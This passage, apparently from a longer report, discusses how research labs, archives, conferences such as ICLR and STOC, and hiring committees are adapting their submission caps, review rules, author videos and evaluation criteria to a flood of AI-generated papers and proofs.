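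SocArXiv is outside the labs' control, gives papers DOIs and keeps their revisions. Its moderators have to approve every new version, so it is a bad place for a lab that expects to correct hundreds of papers. It is still a reasonable choice for a single social science study that a researcher has checked and will defend.

### Where to post each kind of result

The table assumes that the lab has already decided to make the result public. Zenodo stands for any independent archive that issues permanent identifiers.

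| Kind of result | Where to post it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| A proof that a person understands and will sign | arXiv, whether or not a model found the proof | Two new papers a month for each submitter; disclose the model's part |
| A Lean-verified proof that nobody understands | Zenodo for the paper and code, and Palomar, the registry of Lean proofs | Name someone who will handle corrections |
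| A proof with no Lean version and no expert reader | ProofForum, with a copy in Zenodo | State clearly that nobody has checked it |
| Hundreds of proofs at once | Zenodo, with one record per manuscript, and GitHub for the working copy | Move papers to arXiv one at a time, as people learn them |
| A specialist's explanation of an AI-generated proof | arXiv, under the specialist's name | Cite the exact version of the original |
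| A survey or position paper in computer science | A journal or conference first, then arXiv | arXiv requires proof of acceptance |
| A social science study that a researcher has checked | SocArXiv, with the data and code in an archive | Moderators approve each revision |
| A paper written entirely by a model, with no human author | aiXiv, with a copy in Zenodo | Specialists may not see it |
| Failed attempts at open problems | ProofForum or Zenodo, as a single list | Give the model, the date and the number of attempts |

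## Submitting to journals and conferences

When a lab puts a proof in a public archive, only people who choose to read it spend time on it. If the lab submits the proof to a journal or conference, an editor has to find specialists to review it, and those specialists will have less time for other people's papers.

AGMAI wants labs to submit only results that a person fully understands, and the usual reasons for peer review support that rule. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, lists four purposes of peer review in *Submission policies for ICLR 2027*: picking out work that deserves wide attention, pushing authors to improve it, showing outsiders which findings are credible, and helping institutions decide who gets jobs and money.

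Submitting a Lean-verified proof that nobody understands to a journal or conference has little benefit. Nobody can answer the referees' questions, specialists can read the proof in the archive to judge whether it deserves attention, and a company doesn't need publications for career advancement. Once a mathematician has written an account of the proof that she can defend, she can submit that account under her own name.

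A lab has more reason to submit early when its findings come from data, because Lean can't check them and reviewers may notice that a study compared the wrong groups or left out an obvious explanation. The lab still needs someone who can answer questions about the data.

### Asking reviewers first

In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI tested whether papers written entirely by AI could pass peer review. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers chose an ICLR workshop on the limitations of deep learning, which welcomed negative results, and gave their system, The AI Scientist, the workshop's broad theme. The system proposed ideas, wrote and ran the code, analyzed the results and wrote the papers. Staff kept the most promising outputs at each stage and picked three finished papers, but did not edit them.

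ICLR's leadership, the workshop's organizers and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved the test. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the company and the organizers limited the test to three papers to avoid overburdening the reviewers. They also agreed beforehand that Sakana would withdraw the papers regardless of their scores, because scientists had not yet decided whether such work should appear alongside papers written by humans.

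One paper, which reported a failed attempt to help neural networks generalize, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two papers scored below the threshold. The organizers said they would very probably have accepted the first paper, but because Sakana was withdrawing it, they skipped the final review, at which they could have rejected it.

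The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Even if each AI paper had the same 70% chance as a typical submission, there was about a 22% chance that no more than one of the three would be accepted. The test was therefore too small to show whether the system was better or worse than the workshop's usual authors. Sakana's researchers thought none of the papers was good enough for the main conference. They also found citation errors, including one that credited a famous type of neural network from 1997 to a 2016 source by someone else. Models have improved so much since then that the scores are mostly of historical interest, but the procedure is still worth copying.

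Two other companies, Intology and Autoscience, also had AI-generated studies accepted at ICLR workshops that year. TechCrunch's *Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity* (2025) reports that neither told ICLR's leaders beforehand. Several academics objected that the companies had used volunteer reviewers to get publicity.

They were right to object. People review papers without pay to help colleagues and keep up with their field, and they may not want to test a company's product on the same terms. The companies could have warned reviewers without biasing them, as Sakana did by telling reviewers about the AI papers without identifying them. The SODA authors who never read their own paper had even less excuse, because they submitted it more than a year after the ICLR dispute.

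A group that wants to use peer review as an experiment should get permission from the organizers, let reviewers decline, agree on a small number of papers and say what it will do with the reviews. An ordinary submission needs no special consent, but the group still owes reviewers the same checks and disclosures it would make before posting the paper, and someone should read the paper closely before it reaches them.

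The same problem can arise outside peer review. On October 30, 2026, Caltech was due to begin a "Mathathon" in which participants would use $2 million in AI credits from Anthropic and OpenAI to prompt models to solve open research problems. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026) predicted that mathematicians would spend the following weeks and months checking the results without pay or credit. Sponsors of such events could answer much of this criticism by also paying for checking. At $100 an hour, $200,000 in cash, a tenth of the value of the AI credits, would pay for 2,000 hours.

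### Caps on the number of papers

For 2027, ICLR introduced a limit of 20 submissions per author. It also limited people who have never published at a major conference in AI or a neighboring field to one submission, unless a co-author is qualified to review for the conference.

Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded the limit of 20 papers the year before, and none of them had more than 20 accepted. The organizers find it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but they worried that a lower limit, introduced at short notice, would hurt junior members of large research groups. They mainly want the limit to discourage spam and stop a qualified reviewer from lending their name to an unlimited number of newcomers' papers.

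The limit on newcomers affects more papers. About 20% of the roughly 20,000 submissions to ICLR 2026 had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and about 40% of those, or around 1,600, came from people who had submitted several such papers. The limit would have let each of these people keep one paper, so it would have removed less than 8% of all submissions. The organizers expected the share without a reviewer to be much higher for 2027, so the limit may have kept out more papers that year, but ICLR still received about 60,000 submissions.

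The rule also keeps out some good work. The newcomers' papers that reached full review in 2026 were accepted at about half the rate of papers with an author on the program committee, so many of them were worth publishing. ICLR admits that the rule may hurt established researchers from other fields and junior researchers whose good papers had bad luck with earlier reviews. The rule also gives newcomers a reason to offer a qualified reviewer "gift authorship" of work the reviewer had no part in. The organizers ask people to report this, but will struggle to distinguish a gift from a small contribution.

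STOC, the theoretical computer science conference, set a limit of five submissions per author for 2027. Unlike arXiv's cap, which applies only to the person who submits a paper, STOC's limit applies to everyone listed as an author, so anyone who accepts gift authorship loses one of their five places. But in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), Lance Fortnow worries about students with an active advisor. If an advisor has written a paper with each of eight students, three of them must wait or leave the advisor's name off a paper the advisor contributed to.

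STOC received 1,665 submissions, according to its public list. That is about twice as many as in each of the previous two years and slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the program committee thought reasonable to expect. Nobody knows how many there would have been without the cap on submissions per author. The cap can stop one person from sending fifty papers, but the total can still grow if several hundred people each send one more.

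### STOC's other experiments

STOC's 99-member program committee voted for several more changes after what it describes as intense debates. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee worries about authors who use AI to solve an important problem without understanding it. Such authors could not answer basic questions at the conference, which researchers attend partly to learn from one another. The committee calls the new rules experiments and plans to change the ones that don't work.

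The first change is that reviewers can see who wrote each paper. STOC had hidden authors' names since 2023, but the committee now wants authors to stand behind their work, and knowing the names makes it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest. But reviewers may trust a famous author and doubt an unknown one. ICLR hides names during review and publishes them afterward, even for rejected papers. Authors still risk embarrassment if they submit something careless, and reviewers have less chance to favor their friends. STOC could hardly do the same because it asks authors to appear on video.

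STOC also makes every submission public. The committee hopes this will discourage rushed drafts, and reviewers can give a public paper to an AI model without breaking confidentiality. Fortnow points out that authors used to submit preliminary results and extend them before publication. Now a competitor can read the submission and ask a model to extend the results first. Authors may hold work back, or use AI to finish the extensions before they submit.

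STOC's original call for papers required authors to post their submissions on arXiv, but the organizers later decided to post them on their own site. The original rule could have sent arXiv's moderators as many as 1,665 papers around one deadline, about 4% of a month's submissions, though many authors probably posted there anyway.

STOC's most unusual requirement is a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains the problem, the main ideas and the hardest steps. Under its *Author Video Instructions*, AI can help with the slides and editing, but an author has to give the talk and be visible. The video can't correct a mistake in the paper or supply a missing proof. Only the committee and reviewers can watch it, and they don't have to. If each of the 1,665 videos had one viewer on the committee, its members would spend about seven hours each watching.

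A video is a reasonable test, but it is easier than a seminar because nobody can interrupt to ask why a step works. An author can also memorize a script that a model wrote. Fortnow thinks viewers would notice, which is probably true unless the author is good at acting. When reviewers suspect a paper, a ten-minute live conversation would be harder to fake.

The video may also hurt some authors more than the committee intends. STOC says reviewers mainly evaluate the paper, but its instructions let them reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. Fortnow worries about authors who aren't native speakers of English. Reviewers could also reject an excellent theorem because its author was nervous on camera. It would be fairer for them to ask questions after a poor talk and reject the paper only if the answers are poor too.

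STOC expects authors to disclose how they used AI. In *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, Gasarch (2026) understands that the disclosure won't count against a paper, and asks how anyone should use it. Referees should look for errors and missing citations whether a person or a model wrote the proof. The committee could use the disclosures to decide which videos to watch, since an author is less likely to be able to explain a paper in which the model supplied every answer.

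Other theorists haven't yet agreed to copy these rules. FOCS, another leading conference in the field, is surveying researchers about caps, videos, public submissions and anonymity (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026, *FOCS community survey*). The survey also asks whether papers written only by humans should face a different standard from AI-assisted ones. It isn't binding and is open until January 4, 2027.

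### Separate tracks

A conference could ban AI-written papers, but at least one has dropped a similar rule. In 2026, FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, prohibited authors from generating text with language models. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) announce in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* that authors may now generate content with AI if they disclose it and take full responsibility for it.

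In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, the theoretical computer scientist Uriel Feige (2026) proposes that papers compete with others that used AI to a similar extent. Feige suggests four classes, though a conference might combine some of them. The conference would accept the best papers in each track.

| Class | What authors declare | Whether reviewers may use AI |
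|---|---|---|
| No AI | They used no AI tools | Only if the paper is already public or the authors agree |
| AI acknowledged | AI did too little to merit co-authorship, and less than each author did | The conference decides |
| AI as a coauthor | Every author contributed significantly, with help from named AI tools | The conference decides |
| AI as the main contributor | Which tools they used, and that they can present the paper and answer questions | Yes |

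Feige wants to preserve a community of people who can reason about mathematics by themselves, including students who may train for a period without AI. Under this system, those students would compete with other people instead of with a model that can try a thousand approaches overnight. People who can't afford the best models would benefit too.

The system depends on honest declarations. If 100 papers competed for 30 places in the track without AI, and 1,000 competed for 30 places in the track where AI was the main contributor, falsely declaring that an average paper from the second track was written without AI would raise its chance of acceptance from 3% to 30%. Feige leaves open how many places each track should get. A conference could reduce the temptation to lie by accepting similar proportions in each track, but the track with the most AI-generated papers would then take up most of the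 program.

The second class would also be awkward for large teams. It requires every author to have contributed more than all the AI tools combined, so if one of six authors proved only a small lemma, a modest amount of AI help could move the whole paper into the third class. The team might drop that author's name to avoid this.

Agents4Science, an online conference organized by James Zou of Stanford University and colleagues in October 2025, required an AI system to be the main author of each paper. AI systems also wrote the first reviews, and human experts then assessed the most promising papers. The conference received more than 300 submissions and accepted 48.

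Everyone involved knew it was an experiment, so nobody had grounds for the complaint made against Intology and Autoscience. AI reviewers did the first screening, which left people far fewer papers to read, but the human experts could not tell how many good papers had been removed. A conference like this is a good place to study AI-generated research, but acceptance there is weak evidence that a result is sound or important.

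### Fees and reviewing duties

A submission fee would discourage authors from sending weak papers, and the conference could use the money to pay reviewers. But a fee high enough to deter a company would exclude many students. A company that can spend hundreds of dollars finding a proof would hardly notice another $100 to submit it, but $100 would be a significant expense for a doctoral student without a grant, especially in a country where it is a large part of a month's pay.

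A journal could return the fee if its editors send the paper to reviewers. If the journal rejected papers without review as often as *Organization Science* does, a refundable $100 fee would cost authors an average of about $70 for each heavily AI-written paper and about $44 for each paper with little or no AI writing. The penalty for heavy AI use would be small, and many honest authors would lose money too.

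Asking authors to review other people's papers is fairer to those with little money. If each submission gets three reviews, its authors could be asked to write three in return. Someone who submits five papers alone would have to write fifteen, which would take 120 to 150 hours at the pace Greiffenhagen's mathematicians described. Few people could do that on top of writing five good papers, so the duty would limit submissions without a fixed cap. It would be hardest on people who teach a lot or have young children.

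An AI company could meet this obligation by paying its staff mathematicians to review papers. They would need to decline to review competitors' work and papers on problems their company is trying to solve. Newcomers don't yet know enough to review well, which is why ICLR limits the number of papers they can submit without a qualified co-author.

Reviewers who take part only because they have to may have a model write their reviews. Miryam Naddaf reported in *Nature* that the detection company Pangram Labs classified about 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. If AI-generated reviews were spread at random, a paper with four reviews would have about a 61% chance of getting at least one. Detection isn't perfect, but a conference that doubles its reviewing duties may get more text without much more human judgment.

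### Limits on AI in reviewing

Some conferences forbid reviewers to use AI on submissions. WG, a conference on graphs in computer science, doesn't let reviewers upload them to generative AI tools. An unpublished paper is confidential, and a reviewer may not know what the tool's owner will do with it. STOC avoids this problem by making submissions public. It lets reviewers use AI to check proofs and search for earlier work, but expects them to evaluate the paper themselves and describe their AI use in each review.

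As a compromise, Feige suggests that reviewers of confidential papers could use AI to check facts but not to improve on the results. Otherwise a reviewer could ask a model for a stronger theorem and publish it before the authors. Editors would have trouble enforcing this rule, because the reviewer could plausibly have had the same idea independently.

AAAI, the AI conference, tested AI reviews on a much larger scale for 2026. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote an extra review for each of the nearly 23,000 papers that reached human reviewers. Verma reports that it produced all of them in less than 24 hours. In a survey, authors and committee members found the AI reviews useful, and preferred them to human reviews for technical accuracy and for suggestions on improving the paper, but thought they tended to overemphasize minor issues.

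About half of the committee members and chairs who responded said the AI reviews found problems that human reviewers would have missed. Around one in seven said an AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper, and more than half said it had not. The AI reviews may be well worth having if those changes were improvements, but a survey can't establish that. To find out, a conference could have independent experts reassess some of the papers whose evaluations changed.

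The trial also didn't reduce human reviewing, because every paper still got at least two human reviews. AAAI could save time by replacing one of them with an AI review, but reviewers would then have to trust the system more than they did in the trial. A safer way to save time would be to let authors see the AI review and fix technical problems before human reviewers read the paper, as STOC did in 2026. Reviewers could then concentrate on whether the result matters.

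### Fewer papers, or the same papers elsewhere

A conference can reduce its own reviewing load without reducing the total. Under a cap of five submissions per author, someone with eight theory papers can send five to STOC and three to a conference with a later deadline, where reviewers will spend just as long on them. Stricter standards can have the same effect. If authors keep resubmitting until they are accepted, a paper goes through an average of four rounds of review when every conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, and five when every conference accepts a fifth. Caps and rejections reduce the total only if authors abandon their weakest papers.

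Separate tracks for AI-generated papers don't reduce the total number of submissions, but they can protect some reviewers. A conference can decide in advance how much reviewing time to give these papers, so that a surge of them doesn't take time away from other papers. Faster AI reviews could increase submissions, because an author who gets an answer in a day can try another conference the next day.

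A video is more likely to reduce the total because making one takes about the same time for every paper. A video that takes a day to prepare adds about 1% to the work on a six-month project but doubles the work on a paper produced in a day. A reviewing duty works in a similar way. Videos will have less effect if many conferences require them, since authors can reuse a recording after a rejection, but authors would still have to learn enough to make it once.

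### What hiring committees count

The main reason people write so many papers is that universities reward them for it, and none of these rules changes that. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, repeats the joke that "Deans can't read but they can count", and says his computer science colleagues too often count papers as well. He quotes a statement in which a group of theory faculty ask hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. They also ask committees to test candidates' understanding of these works more thoroughly than before, for example in a "chalk talk", where the candidate explains the argument at a blackboard and the faculty ask questions.

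In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts writes that similar limits are already common in Europe. German and Dutch research funders assess candidates on a few selected publications, and the European Research Council allows up to ten. Every hiring committee Huiberts has served on asked for three papers, though only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did the same. Under a three-paper limit, a new paper helps a candidate only if it is better than their third-best so far, so there is little point rushing out a weekend project with ChatGPT. Huiberts publishes about one paper a year and has had stable employment.

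The limit weakens the incentive to write many papers but doesn't remove it. If the quality of each paper were a matter of luck, a candidate who wrote five could expect the third-best to be about average, while a candidate who wrote thirty could expect the third-best to be better than about 90% of papers. Someone who uses AI to generate thirty papers therefore still has an advantage if the committee judges only the three it sees. The chalk talk helps counter this advantage because the candidate has to understand all three papers well enough to answer questions.

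Hiring committees can't hear a chalk talk from every applicant, so they will still have to choose a shortlist from written material. Fortnow doubts that AI disclosures will help much, because people will word them carefully once their jobs depend on them. Many recommendation letters now seem to be AI-generated too. He suggests that an AI interviewer could check how well applicants understand their own research, but suspects that departments would be uncomfortable with it. Departments might reasonably use one to decide whom to interview in person, though not whom to reject.

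The July 2026 cutoff favors people who already had many papers by then. A postdoc with fifteen earlier papers can show all of them plus three new ones, while a student who began research that summer can show only three. This advantage will fade as older papers matter less, but it will affect hiring over the next few years, when many young mathematicians already expect more trouble finding a post. Committees could remove the advantage by asking everyone for three papers from any year.

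The mathematicians who met at Harvard in October want to change both what counts as good work and how much of it committees consider. Harvard CMSA recommends giving more credit for exposition and less for being first, and recognizing good questions, formalization and work on shared resources. It also recommends crediting independent proofs and meaningful partial progress even when AI-generated work overlaps with them. A student who has spent three years on a problem could then still use that work in a job application after a lab releases a solution.

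Harvard CMSA also suggests that departments consider accepting research statements without future plans for now, presumably because a model may solve a candidate's problem before the job begins. Applicants could instead submit explanatory videos or writing for different audiences. The report acknowledges that many of its proposed changes may temporarily give faculty more work, which seems likely because reading an explanation carefully takes much longer than counting publications.

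If departments count expositions as they used to count theorems, applicants will have models write those too. A better test would give candidates an unfamiliar AI-generated proof, a week to study it with any tools they like, and an hour to teach it to the department. That would favor confident speakers and people with a free week, so departments should pay candidates for their time and judge them mainly on how they answer questions.
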